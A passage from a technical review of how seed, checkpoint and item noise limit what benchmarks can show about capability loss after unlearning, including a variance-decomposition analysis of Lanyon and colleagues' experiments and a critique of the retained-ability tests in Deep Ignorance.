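Madaan and colleagues compared discrete scores, such as accuracy, with continuous ones by dividing each mean score by its standard deviation across the ten final models. The continuous score was the probability of an answer option for multiple-choice tests and the negative log-likelihood of the correct text for written answers. Using continuous scores raised the ratio from 7 to 124 on HumanEval, from 199 to 1,641 on PIQA and from 608 to 1,921 on HellaSwag.

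The multiple-choice figures make the continuous scores look better than they are. On standard MMLU, where the models were guessing, the ratio was 348 even though the score contained almost no information about knowledge. The average probability was 0.251, most of which was the chance level of 0.25. When chance is subtracted from both kinds of score, accuracy has the higher ratio on HellaSwag (about 390 against 230), PIQA (70 against 53) and MMLU without listed options (101 against 50), while the continuous score still has the higher ratio on ARC-Challenge and COPA.

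A better comparison divides the differences between models by the noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) computed this ratio for models with about a billion weights, using bits per byte as the continuous score. Bits per byte is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. Switching to it raised the ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 1.5 to 64.8 on BoolQ. The ratio rose only from 11.8 to 14.9 on HellaSwag, and it fell from 4.6 to 3.6 on WinoGrande.

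Continuous scores are therefore most useful for code and mathematics, where accuracy is noisiest. They can't replace accuracy as evidence that a model has kept an ability, because they only measure the probability the model assigns to a correct answer the tester supplies, and a model could score well on that and still fail to write a working program.

### Signal, noise and the last checkpoints

Heineman and colleagues wanted to know which benchmarks let developers choose between training methods on the basis of small, cheap models. They define two quantities. If m₁, m₂, … are the scores of different models trained with similar amounts of computation, and m̄ is their mean, then

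signal = max |mⱼ − mₖ| / m̄,

which is the gap between the best and worst models relative to the average. Noise comes from a single training run. It is the standard deviation of the scores at the last *n* checkpoints, divided by their mean. The signal-to-noise ratio is the first divided by the second.

The table shows results for two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model family, with noise measured across the last 30 checkpoints. SQuAD tests whether the model can find an answer in a passage.

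| Benchmark | Noise at 7B, as % of the score | Ratio at 7B | Ratio at 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 23.9 | 8.2 |
| PIQA | 0.4 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| WinoGrande | 0.8 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| SQuAD | 0.6 | 9.8 | 3.9 |
| BoolQ | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| TriviaQA | 0.3 | 47.0 | 27.2 |
| MMLU | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| HumanEval | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| MBPP | 7.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| GSM8K | 5.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 |

TriviaQA has the highest ratio at both sizes. BoolQ has the lowest, which makes it a weak choice as the only reading test in a suite. But a high ratio doesn't always mean low noise. At 7B, GSM8K's noise is thirteen times as large as PIQA's, yet its ratio is higher because models differ so much in mathematics. The noise column is more relevant than the ratio for detecting a loss of a few points.

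The MMLU noise at 7B is probably misleading, because a single odd score may explain most of it. Heineman and colleagues repeatedly drew five of the 30 checkpoints and checked whether their standard deviation was at most twice that of all 30. It was in 83% of draws for MMLU, and in every draw for nearly every other test. If one checkpoint scored far from the rest, 25/30, or 83%, of draws would exclude it, which matches the MMLU result. At 13B, the noise on MMLU was only 0.6% of the score.

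#### A cheap substitute for new seeds

Saved checkpoints cost nothing extra to train. To find out whether they can stand in for new seeds, Heineman and colleagues trained twenty more models with a billion weights, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. They averaged the last checkpoints of each run and calculated how much these averages varied between runs. Across benchmarks, the noise between checkpoints tracked the noise from initial weights with an R² of 0.82 and the noise from data order with an R² of 0.86. (An R² of 1 would mean that either could be predicted exactly from the other.)

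A likely reason is that every small change to the weights, whether from another thousand training steps or a new seed, flips borderline answers, so scores on tests with many borderline questions vary in both cases. About twenty checkpoints are enough for a usable estimate. For 34 of 39 benchmarks and averages, the estimate from twenty was usually within 20% of the value from all thirty.

The R² values show which benchmarks are noisier than others, but not that checkpoint noise and seed noise are equal in size, so a developer can't report the checkpoint figure as seed noise. The checkpoints of one run also share their initial weights and most of their training, so they can't show how often a whole run goes wrong.

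Variation between checkpoints is an even weaker substitute for retraining when an intervention is applied after training. The last checkpoints of pretraining contain none of the intervention's own randomness, such as the random vector in RMU. Checkpoints saved during unlearning do contain it, but their scores can also change steadily as unlearning continues. When Ko and colleagues trained with LLMU, answers on topics near the removed one became much worse between steps 600 and 740, so a standard deviation over those steps would include this damage as well as noise. Heineman and colleagues limit their conclusions to noise during training.

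### Repeating a fine-tuning run

Most unlearning methods are a form of fine-tuning, so reruns of ordinary fine-tuning give a closer comparison. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained an open model from Alibaba to reason in Greek. The model has 36 billion weights, about four billion of them active for each token. They spent weeks comparing training data and methods before rerunning one recipe with new seeds. The seed determined the order of the data and the starting values of a small set of added weights. The model answered with greedy decoding.

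The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a thousand questions. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, and their range of 7.7 points is larger than any effect of data or method that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured from single runs. They put the noise from the choice of questions at ±3.4 points and describe the variation between training runs as roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds is about two and a half times that.

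The weak run's results looked like a selective loss. It scored 35.6% on logic, compared with 56.2% and 54.0% in the other two runs, and it left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3%. Other behavior hardly differed between the runs; all three models reasoned in Greek and wrote traces of similar length. If the weak run had been the only one after an intervention, a researcher might have concluded that the intervention damaged logical reasoning.

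Three runs give only a rough estimate of seed noise. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculate how many seeds each of two methods needs for a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the 5% level:

n ≈ 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ/Δ)²,

where σ is the seed standard deviation. With σ = 4.4, a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 seeds per method and one of 3.2 points takes 40. By the same formula, a one-point difference would take over 400.

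Seed noise varies between fine-tuning methods. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two methods on held-out TriviaQA questions. Three runs of plain fine-tuning scored between 52.0% and 52.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Four runs of a more elaborate method scored between 66.5% and 69.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, about sixteen times as large. Researchers therefore have to measure seed noise for each intervention.

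### Testing the same model again

Scores can also change when the weights stay the same. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models with 20 evaluation seeds each on competition mathematics. AIME'24 has 30 questions and AMC'23 has 40, so one answer is worth 2.5 to 3.3 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds.

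The upper figure is probably a range. If a model samples each answer independently, the standard deviation on 30 questions can't exceed 0.5/√30, or 9.1 points. In the paper's table of final results, no standard deviation is above 9.0 on any test. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, most models varied by less than two points, but two varied by 5.5 and 6.5. Independent sampling would be unlikely to produce that much variation, so something probably shifted many answers together.

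Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging over at least ten evaluation seeds on small tests, which would reduce a standard deviation of six points to about two. They also found that the same model's average on AIME'24 differed by up to eight points between computer clusters. Developers should therefore test a model before and after an intervention on the same machines and software, rather than compare a new score with a published one.

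Wang calculates that, for a typical pair of models that solve about half the problems on HumanEval, a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant with one answer per problem and no pairing. Either pairing or averaging over several answers per problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Neither method removes the variation from training the model again.

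### What three runs can reveal

Suppose that a developer trains three models with an intervention and three without it, each with its own seed, and wants to detect a one-point loss. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/3). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true loss has to be at least

(1.96 + 0.84) · σ · √(2/3) ≈ 2.3σ.

A one-point loss is therefore detectable if σ is below about 0.44 points, assuming the developer already knows σ. If the developer has to estimate σ from the same six runs, the loss must be at least about 3σ to be detectable.

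The table applies the 2.3σ rule. Where Madaan and colleagues report no useful value, it uses OLMo 2's checkpoint noise and an assumed score, so those rows are rough guesses.

| Family | Benchmark | σ, in points | Basis | Smallest detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | HellaSwag | 0.21 | ten seeds | 0.5 |
| Commonsense | PIQA | 0.41 | ten seeds | 0.9 |
| Commonsense | WinoGrande | 0.6 | 7B checkpoints, score of 75% | 1.4 |
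| Reading | BoolQ | 1.3 | 7B checkpoints, score of 80% | 2.9 |
| Closed-book knowledge | TriviaQA | 0.45 | ten seeds | 1.0 |
| Closed-book knowledge | Natural Questions | 0.60 | ten seeds | 1.4 |
| Substitute for closed-book | MMLU | 0.4 | 13B checkpoints, score of 60% | 0.8 |
| Code | HumanEval | 1.11 | ten seeds, score of 12% | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 3.4 | 7B checkpoints, score of 64% | 7.8 |

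Commonsense tests can reveal a one-point loss if the suite includes HellaSwag or PIQA. Among closed-book knowledge tests, TriviaQA is barely sensitive enough and Natural Questions is not. BoolQ, HumanEval and GSM8K can't reveal a loss that small with three runs. GSM8K's ten-seed value of 0.41 points seems low enough to reveal one, but it comes from models that solved only 4% of the problems.

The same figures apply to non-inferiority tests. With three runs with the intervention and three without, an intervention that leaves the expected score unchanged has an 80% chance of passing on HellaSwag if the margin is half a point. BoolQ requires a margin of almost three points for the same chance.

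The calculation changes if the developer applies an intervention three times to one finished model, because the training seed no longer adds variation. If the baseline score has no sampling noise, the smallest detectable loss is 1.6σ, where σ is now the noise of the intervention itself. Based on the fine-tuning results, that loss would be 0.2 points with the steadier method on TriviaQA, 2.6 with the other method and about 7 with the Greek recipe.

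All of these figures describe losses on one fixed set of questions. Estimates of the loss in the underlying ability are also subject to item noise, the error from the choice of questions, which more seeds can't reduce. If an intervention's effect on the chance of a correct answer varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, item noise adds a standard error of 0.2 points on HellaSwag and 1.6 on HumanEval. A one-point loss of coding ability would then be too small to detect reliably with HumanEval.

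## An experiment that separated training seeds from unlearning seeds

Running an intervention three times on one finished model shows how much the results vary between runs, but not whether another starting model, trained in the same way with a different seed, would have lost more or less. Lanyon and colleagues measured both kinds of variation and found that the choice of starting model often affects the result more than the seed used for unlearning. Most of their evidence comes from image classifiers, which are small enough to train many times. They have much less evidence on language models.

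Earlier papers had noticed this problem. *Deep Unlearn* (2024) applied each unlearning method to ten image classifiers with different initialization seeds, and the results varied between classifiers. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) analyzed the best entries to an unlearning competition with nearly 1,200 teams. They pointed out that valid statistics would require averaging over training seeds, but according to Lanyon and colleagues, they used single training seeds in their experiments. They also found that the leading methods ranked the same under several versions of their evaluation, though the ranking could still change with a new starting model.

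### Seventy-five networks, ten runs each

The main experiment uses ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, and CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes. A second version, CIFAR-20, sorts the same pictures into 20 broader classes. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train 75 networks from scratch that differ only in their training seed.
2. Pick a class to forget, and apply an unlearning method to each network ten times with ten different unlearning seeds.
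3. Measure accuracy on test pictures of the forgotten class (forget accuracy) and on test pictures of the other classes (retain accuracy).

Lanyon and colleagues removed whole classes from CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20, and narrower classes within the broad ones, such as one kind of tree when the network should still recognize the others. They tried five classes in each of these three settings and got 750 results for each method and forgotten class.

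They tested five methods, two of them in two versions, which makes seven variants:

- **Random Labels** gives the forget pictures random wrong labels and trains on them together with the retain set.
- **Bad Teacher** trains the network to imitate an incompetent model on the forget pictures.
- **UNSIR** trains on artificial noise that damages the forgotten class, then repairs the network with retained pictures.
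- **SSD** shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set.
- **LFSSD** is a variant of SSD that rescales the importance of weights within each layer.

SSD and LFSSD should involve no randomness, but the original code introduced some. A weight's importance should be the average of its squared gradients, where a gradient measures how strongly the error on one picture responds to that weight. The code instead averaged the gradients within each batch of pictures before squaring them. Positive and negative gradients in the same batch then canceled out, so the result depended on how the unlearning seed shuffled the pictures. Lanyon and colleagues tested both the original code and a corrected version that always gives the same result from the same starting network.

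### Splitting the variance

Let Zᵢⱼ be the retain accuracy after unlearning run *j* on starting model *i*. It has three parts:

Zᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the average over all possible models and runs, aᵢ is the average for model *i* minus μ, and bᵢⱼ is the result of run *j* on model *i* minus that model's average. σ²_train is the variance of aᵢ, and σ²_unlearn is the variance of bᵢⱼ within a model, averaged over models.

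Suppose that a researcher averages J runs on one model. All J runs share the same aᵢ, so averaging does nothing to it, while the variance of the bᵢⱼ part falls to σ²_unlearn/J. Averaging over I independently trained models then divides everything by I:

Var(average) = (1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J).

With enough runs, the second term approaches zero. The first term does not contain J, so only more starting models can reduce it.

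The formula assumes that every run has its own unlearning seed. If a researcher reused the same ten seeds on every model, one unusually favorable seed could raise the results for all the models at once.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from the starting model:

ρ = σ²_train / (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn).

It is also the correlation between two runs on the same model. At ρ = 0 the starting model makes no difference, and at ρ = 1 the unlearning seed makes none, as with a deterministic method. If σ² is the total variance of a single result, the formula becomes

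Var(average) = (σ²/I) · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J).

For Bad Teacher's retain accuracy, ρ is 0.54. Averaging ten runs on one model gives a variance of 0.54 + 0.46/10 = 0.586 times that of a single run, a reduction of 41%. A million runs would reduce it by only 46%. One run on each of two starting models reduces it by 50%, more than any number of runs on one model could.

Error bars from ten runs on one model are also misleading. Those runs differ only in bᵢⱼ, so a researcher would calculate a standard error of σ√(0.46/10), or 0.21σ. The real standard error is σ√0.586, or 0.77σ, which is 3.6 times as large. A supposed 95% interval from the ten runs would contain the true average less than half the time. For a deterministic method, the ten runs would be identical and the error bar would be zero, however much the starting models varied.

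Estimating both variances requires several starting models and at least two unlearning runs on each. The variance among runs on the same model estimates σ²_unlearn. The variance of the model averages, minus σ²_unlearn/J, estimates σ²_train, where J is the number of runs per model.

### Dividing a budget

Starting models usually cost much more than unlearning runs, so a few runs on each model can still be worthwhile. Let c_train be the cost of training one model and c_unlearn the cost of unlearning and testing once. A budget C pays for I = C/(c_train + J·c_unlearn) models, which makes the variance

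(c_train + J·c_unlearn) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J) / C.

When multiplied out, this has two terms that depend on J. One is J·c_unlearn·σ²_train, which grows with J, and the other is c_train·σ²_unlearn/J, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal:

J = √( (1 − ρ)/ρ · c_train/c_unlearn ).

Lanyon and colleagues round this up to a whole number, then train as many models as the budget allows.

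Bad Teacher is a useful check on the rule. Training a network takes 973 seconds, unlearning takes 3 and testing takes 180. The rule gives √(0.852 × 973/183) = 2.1, which rounds up to the published three runs per model. (The paper's table lists 3 seconds per run and describes this as including the 180 seconds of testing, which is impossible. Using 3 seconds alone would give 17 runs.) Testing therefore takes up most of the time in each run. The same could happen with a language model if a wide benchmark suite takes longer than a short unlearning procedure.

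The table applies these figures to a budget of ten hours. The last column gives the variance of the average as a percentage of the variance of one result.

| Starting models | Runs per model | Total runs | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191 | 191 | 54.2% |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 4.9% |
| 23 | 3 | 69 | 3.0% |
| 26 | 2 | 52 | 3.0% |
| 31 | 1 | 31 | 3.2% |

One, two or three runs per starting model give almost the same precision, so a researcher who has to guess ρ loses little precision. Using the whole budget on a single starting model gives about 18 times as much variance as doing three runs per model.

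### Which methods need many starting models

The next table covers the removal of whole classes. The two noise columns show the square root of the average variance, in percentage points of retain accuracy. The last two columns show how many starting models are needed for a 95% interval of ±1 point.

| Method | Noise from training seed | Noise from unlearning seed | ρ | Models for retain accuracy | Models for forget accuracy |
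|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 10.95 | 6.35 | 0.54 | 494 | 2 |
| SSD, corrected | 9.64 | 0 | 1.00 | 358 | 1,749 |
| LFSSD, original code | 3.28 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 43 | 1 |
| LFSSD, corrected | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 1 | 12 |
| UNSIR | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1 | 184 |
| Random Labels | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1 | 1 |

Four of the seven variants have steady retain accuracy, and for UNSIR and Random Labels the unlearning seed contributes more variance than the training seed. SSD's retain accuracy, by contrast, varies by about ten points between starting networks, so a study that used only one network could have reported anything from slight to severe damage. SSD's results also differ widely between forgotten classes, and its average of 494 models has a standard deviation of 752.

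The table shows that one starting model is enough for Random Labels, but Lanyon and colleagues had to train 75 to learn this. A researcher with only one starting model can't tell whether a method behaves like Random Labels or like SSD.

Stable forget accuracy does not imply stable retain accuracy. With the original SSD code, forget accuracy varied by only about a third of a point between starting networks, probably because it was nearly always close to zero. When Lanyon and colleagues removed narrower classes, correcting the code reversed the pattern. The noise in retain accuracy fell from 4.8 points to 0.8, but the noise in forget accuracy rose from 2.5 points to 17. They describe the corrected versions as more stable across training seeds, which is true of retain accuracy but not of SSD's forget accuracy. They kept the old settings, so the corrected method may have been too weak to remove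 the class from some networks.

Seed noise also depends on what the method has to remove. For UNSIR, the training seed caused 22 times as much variance in retain accuracy when the method removed narrower classes instead of whole ones. An interval of ±0.25 points then required 64 starting models instead of four. An estimate of seed noise from one unlearning task may therefore not hold for another, even with the same method and network.

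In a smaller experiment, ten simulated clients jointly trained a model to rank documents for search, and the researchers then tried to unlearn corrupted updates that some of the clients had supplied. Here too, results varied much more across ten training seeds with one unlearning run each than across ten unlearning runs on a single training seed.

### Five language models

Lanyon and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the smallest TOFU task, which removes two authors. They fine-tuned five starting models with different training seeds and ran each unlearning method once on each. With some methods, including gradient ascent, results across the seeds spanned nearly the full range of possible outcomes for both model utility and forget quality.

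This is much weaker evidence than the image experiment. With one unlearning run per model, the spread reflects σ²_train and σ²_unlearn together, so it can't show that the starting models caused the spread. Five results also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. The results appear as points on a chart, without a table of values.

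The spread in forget quality is particularly hard to interpret because that score is a p-value. Even if the unlearned model matched its reference model perfectly, p-values would vary widely between 0 and 1. Model utility doesn't have this problem, so its spread is better evidence that retention depends on the seed. But the experiment included no general benchmarks such as MMLU, HumanEval or GSM8K, so it doesn't show how much those scores vary between starting models after unlearning.

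### Where the ten-minute reply stops

Lanyon and colleagues argue that researchers who can't afford to train several large models from scratch can still use several training seeds, because they don't have to repeat the pretraining. Fine-tuning a new starting model on TOFU took the team about ten minutes, roughly as long as training a ResNet-18. The argument is convincing for small models and benchmarks of this kind, and most TOFU studies could include several training seeds.

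Separating training seeds from unlearning seeds does not work when the target knowledge comes from pretraining, as with the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests and the knowledge of real people that RWKU tests. For RWKU, Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, removed this knowledge from off-the-shelf models without fine-tuning them first, so a new training seed would have meant pretraining the model again.

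Even fine-tuning can take a lot of compute. Garber and Tirer fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight model for their TOFU experiments by making 1,000 passes over the 4,000 question-answer pairs, which takes about 250,000 training steps. Their unlearning method then took 250 steps. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models in four stages on four H100 GPUs. This took two hours for a model with about one billion weights, 12 hours for one with eight billion and a day for one with 14 billion. They said they did not report confidence intervals for every model because the fine-tuning took so much compute.

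Changing the fine-tuning seed also varies only part of the training. All five Llama models in the TOFU experiment share the same pretraining, so the results can't show what would happen if Meta pretrained the model again.

When retraining is impossible, researchers can still apply an unlearning method to several existing models. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to three models, the models' scores fell by similar amounts on MMLU overall but by very different amounts on its virology questions. This kind of comparison can show that a result depends heavily on the model, but it can't isolate the effect of the training seed, because the models also differ in size, design and training data. Alternatively, researchers can limit their claim to the one model they tested.

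### Three unlearning seeds or one

Garber and Tirer ran their method, EMDU, with three unlearning seeds on each of two masked diffusion models, which write by filling in hidden words in any order. They measured retention by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that reappear in the same order in the model's answer. On retained TOFU questions, recall was 0.794 ± 0.008 for one model and 0.857 ± 0.018 for the other. They conclude that the behavior is "a property of the method" and not an accident of one training run.

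The runs support only part of that conclusion. Each set of three runs started from a single fine-tuned model, so the error bars reflect the unlearning and evaluation seeds but not the training seed. The error bars are also rough because they are estimated from only three runs.

The main comparison is probably safe anyway. On the first model, the method that EMDU improves on scored 0.467, which is 0.33 lower. Suppose that training noise were about six times as large as unlearning noise, as with the original LFSSD code. It would still be only about 0.05. Smaller differences are less secure. On the second model, a rival method called gradient difference scored 0.838 in its only run, against 0.855 for EMDU in the main results. That gap is smaller than one standard deviation between EMDU's own runs, so it can't establish that EMDU retains more. (EMDU did remove far more of the target knowledge.)

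In *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) report running their method with one seed. The method uses a graph to find training examples related to the forget set and unlearns those too. On one set of probes, using the graph reduced leakage of the target answers by 12.5 points, with a 95% interval from 8.0 to 17.3, calculated by resampling the targets. They state that the interval does not measure variation across seeds, and list sensitivity to the training seed as a limitation.

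The interval indicates whether the same two unlearned models would show a similar difference on other targets, but not whether two new models would. This matters most for the smaller effects. On TOFU, with the older model GPT-2 Medium, the graph cut leakage in the main test from 93.3% to 46.8%, and seed noise is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The word-overlap score on retained questions rose from 39.1 to 42.4, but a 3.3-point gain from single runs could easily be chance. Repeated runs are therefore more important here for checking the claim about retention than the claim about removal.

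Unlearning is itself a kind of training, so a "training seed" can refer to either the original training or the unlearning. Tang and Khanna report a gain of 0.100 ± 0.003 in their combined score over three "training seeds", while Garber and Tirer refer to repeated unlearning runs as "training draws". Readers need to know whether the researchers made a new starting model for each seed.

### Differences that grow during unlearning

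Yu and colleagues offer a reason why similar starting models can end up far apart. They analyze gradient ascent in linear regression, where a model with weights θ predicts Xθ for the forget data X and the correct answers are *y*. Each step raises the error on those data:

θ_new = θ + (2η/k) · Xᵀ(Xθ − y),

where η is the step size and *k* the number of forget examples. Now apply the same step to two models and subtract one from the other. The answers *y* cancel, and the difference Δ between the weights becomes

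Δ_new = Δ + MΔ, with M = (2η/k) · XᵀX.

In a direction where M multiplies by λ, the difference grows by a factor of 1 + λ at every step. If λ is 0.05, the difference is about 130 times as large after a hundred steps. Differences in directions that the forget data don't affect stay the same.

Yu and colleagues use this result for models that saw the same data in a different order, but the subtraction works for any two starting points, including two training seeds. The result applies directly only to linear models and to gradient ascent on the forget set alone. Many unlearning methods also train on a retain set, which may keep the models from diverging.

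Their experiments with language models also show large differences. They fine-tuned each model on general instructions, TOFU, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests, varying whether the refusals came first, second, third or last in training. They then trained the models to unlearn the refusals. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B after one pass of gradient ascent. The forget score is the drop in the average log-probability of refusal phrases, so a higher score means more forgetting.

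| Position of the refusal stage | Forget score | Change in GSM8K accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.12 | +5.9 |
| Second | 1.37 | −7.5 |
| Third | 2.70 | −22.5 |
| Last | −0.86 | +0.7 |

With the same data and unlearning procedure, the models' changes in mathematics scores differed by 28 points. However, the models that lost the most mathematics also forgot the most refusals, so much of the gap might disappear if the models were compared after forgetting the same amount. The model that learned the refusals last did not forget them at all. In nearly all of the experiments, unlearning was slowest when it came straight after the model had learned the forget set. That is the usual order in TOFU, so results there may not carry over to knowledge that a model learned earlier.

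To check that chance had not produced these patterns, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four seeds on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The 95% intervals were narrow for the first few steps and then steadily widened. The researchers describe the repeats as new unlearning runs, so the widening may come from the unlearning seed alone. They tracked the probability of the refusals rather than any retained ability. If retained scores behave the same way, an estimate of seed noise from a mild intervention will be too small for a stronger one, and developers should measure the noise at the step where they stop unlearning.

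## Deep Ignorance, in which filtered models were pretrained from scratch

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models from scratch, varying the training data but not the seed. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, with or without text related to biological threats. The filtered models come close to the retrained reference that WMDP otherwise lacks. The team reports that filtering suppressed the target knowledge "with no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities".

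### Two filters

Training had two stages. The first used 500 billion tokens of web text. The second, called annealing, used 50 billion tokens, half of them web text and the rest mostly scientific papers, instructions with answers, and Wikipedia.

Deep Ignorance built its filter from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. A small classifier can then check the flagged documents and let the harmless ones through.

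The strong filter discards every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents from the first stage and 9.36% from annealing. The weak filter does the same in the first stage but uses the classifier during annealing, where it removed 4.96%. The two filtered models therefore differ only in their last 50 billion training tokens. They probably share the same first-stage run of 500 billion tokens, since EleutherAI released only one first-stage model with the strong filter. All models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones were trained on some text more than once.

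O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Random samples of what the weak filter removed include virology papers, but also a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programming question about protecting code from reverse engineering. A good benchmark suite would cover the subjects of these false positives as well as harmless biology.

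### The retained-ability tests

*Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the study, explains that general tests show whether filtering is targeted or makes a model safer only by making it worse at everything. EleutherAI chose MMLU, two commonsense tests (PIQA and HellaSwag) and one reading test (LAMBADA).

Deep Ignorance splits MMLU into two parts. One part has 53 of the 57 subjects and measures broad knowledge that has little to do with the filtered text. The other part has high-school and college biology and serves as a near-domain control. Both parts leave out virology and medical genetics because these subjects overlap with WMDP.

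The split can show a biology loss that the overall average would hide, but it has weaknesses. The biology part has only 454 questions, so a difference between two models that score around 50% has a 95% interval of about ±6.5 points. Subjects such as anatomy and clinical knowledge stay in the part without biology, where dozens of unrelated subjects dilute any loss. O'Brien and colleagues also show the two parts only as bars in a chart, while their tables give the overall MMLU score.

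The study compares filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard applied to models that are already trained. Circuit breaking trains a small set of added weights so that activations on hazardous text are at right angles to their original direction, while those on harmless text stay the same. Another version adds latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to bring out unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them. The percentages in the table come from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI's page for the released baseline model. The last two columns are versions of the WMDP biology test.

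| Model | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | WMDP, robust subset | WMDP, options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| Weak filter | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 34.0 | 26.8 |
| Strong filter | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 35.4 | 24.4 |
| Circuit breaking | 43.6 | 76.5 | 45.8 | 50.5 | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| Circuit breaking with adversarial training | 42.7 | 76.2 | 51.9 | 54.9 | 27.4 | 24.4 |
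| Strong filter and circuit breaking | 39.5 | 75.4 | 47.6 | 48.0 | 25.0 | 26.1 |

The unfiltered model scored high enough on all four general tests for a loss to show. After correction for guessing, its scores were 53% on PIQA, 41% on HellaSwag and 27% on MMLU. MMLU left the least room for a score to fall. The strong filter lowered the raw MMLU score by 1.7 points, about 9% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance.

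That loss is also too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Its 95% interval from item noise runs from −2.9 to −0.5 points. In the blog post, EleutherAI acknowledges slight regressions on MMLU under the strong filter. Some of the loss is probably outside biology. The four biology-related subjects have 720 questions in total, and their average score would have to fall by 33 points to explain the whole drop. Since random guessing scores about 25%, that is possible only if the unfiltered model scored above 58% on them.

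Circuit breaking lowered HellaSwag by 5.3 points, a much clearer loss than any from filtering. Deep Ignorance nevertheless describes the effects of filtering and circuit breaking on general ability as similarly minor. Its chart averages PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag into one bar, which reduces the loss to 2.1 points. The paper recommends combining circuit breaking with the strong filter as a layered defense, but this combination lowered MMLU by 5.5 points and HellaSwag by 7.7. Adding adversarial training to the combination brought HellaSwag back to 56.2% and MMLU to 42.1%.

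#### Missing abilities

The suite has no code test, no math test that requires worked solutions and no closed-book test like TriviaQA. The ten models of Madaan and colleagues, which were about the same size but were trained on fewer tokens, scored low on HumanEval (code) and GSM8K (math). If the models in *Deep Ignorance* were similarly weak, their accuracy on those two tests had little room to fall, which partly justifies leaving such tests out. However, the probability the models assign to correct solutions could still have revealed a change.

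Code matters here because most of the documents the filter removed from StackExchange, a site where programmers and others answer questions, were probably removed by mistake. The filter also removed non-technical writing about the pandemic. MMLU dates from 2020, so it can hardly test for that loss. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

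### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

Deep Ignorance reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP biology, its target test, where random guessing scores 25%. It also tested three other language models on the answer options without the questions, and they scored between 50% and 55%. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence of knowledge.

They made two stricter versions:

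1. For the robust subset, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question. This left 868.
2. For the version with hidden options, they removed 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. They scored the remaining 1,076 by comparing the probabilities of the answer texts, corrected for length.

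The second version, which hides the answer options, changed the result more. On the full test, the strongly filtered model scored 39.9% and the unfiltered one 52.8%, so filtering seemed to leave about 54% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. The figure was similar on the robust subset, at 58%. The filtered model still scored 49% on the 405 questions left out of that subset. With the options hidden, it scored at chance, so much of what seemed to be remaining knowledge was probably skill at choosing between the options.

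O'Brien and colleagues also considered whether filtering had made the model less familiar with multiple-choice questions, which would lower its WMDP score even if it had lost no knowledge. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 such questions. Both gained about two points on the robust subset, so the gap between them remained.

The team took less care with the retained-ability tests. It ran MMLU, PIQA and HellaSwag with the default settings of a standard testing package and did not look for shortcuts in them. Points that a model earns through shortcuts look like surviving hazardous knowledge on WMDP, which makes filtering seem less effective, but they look like retained knowledge on MMLU, which makes filtering seem less harmful.

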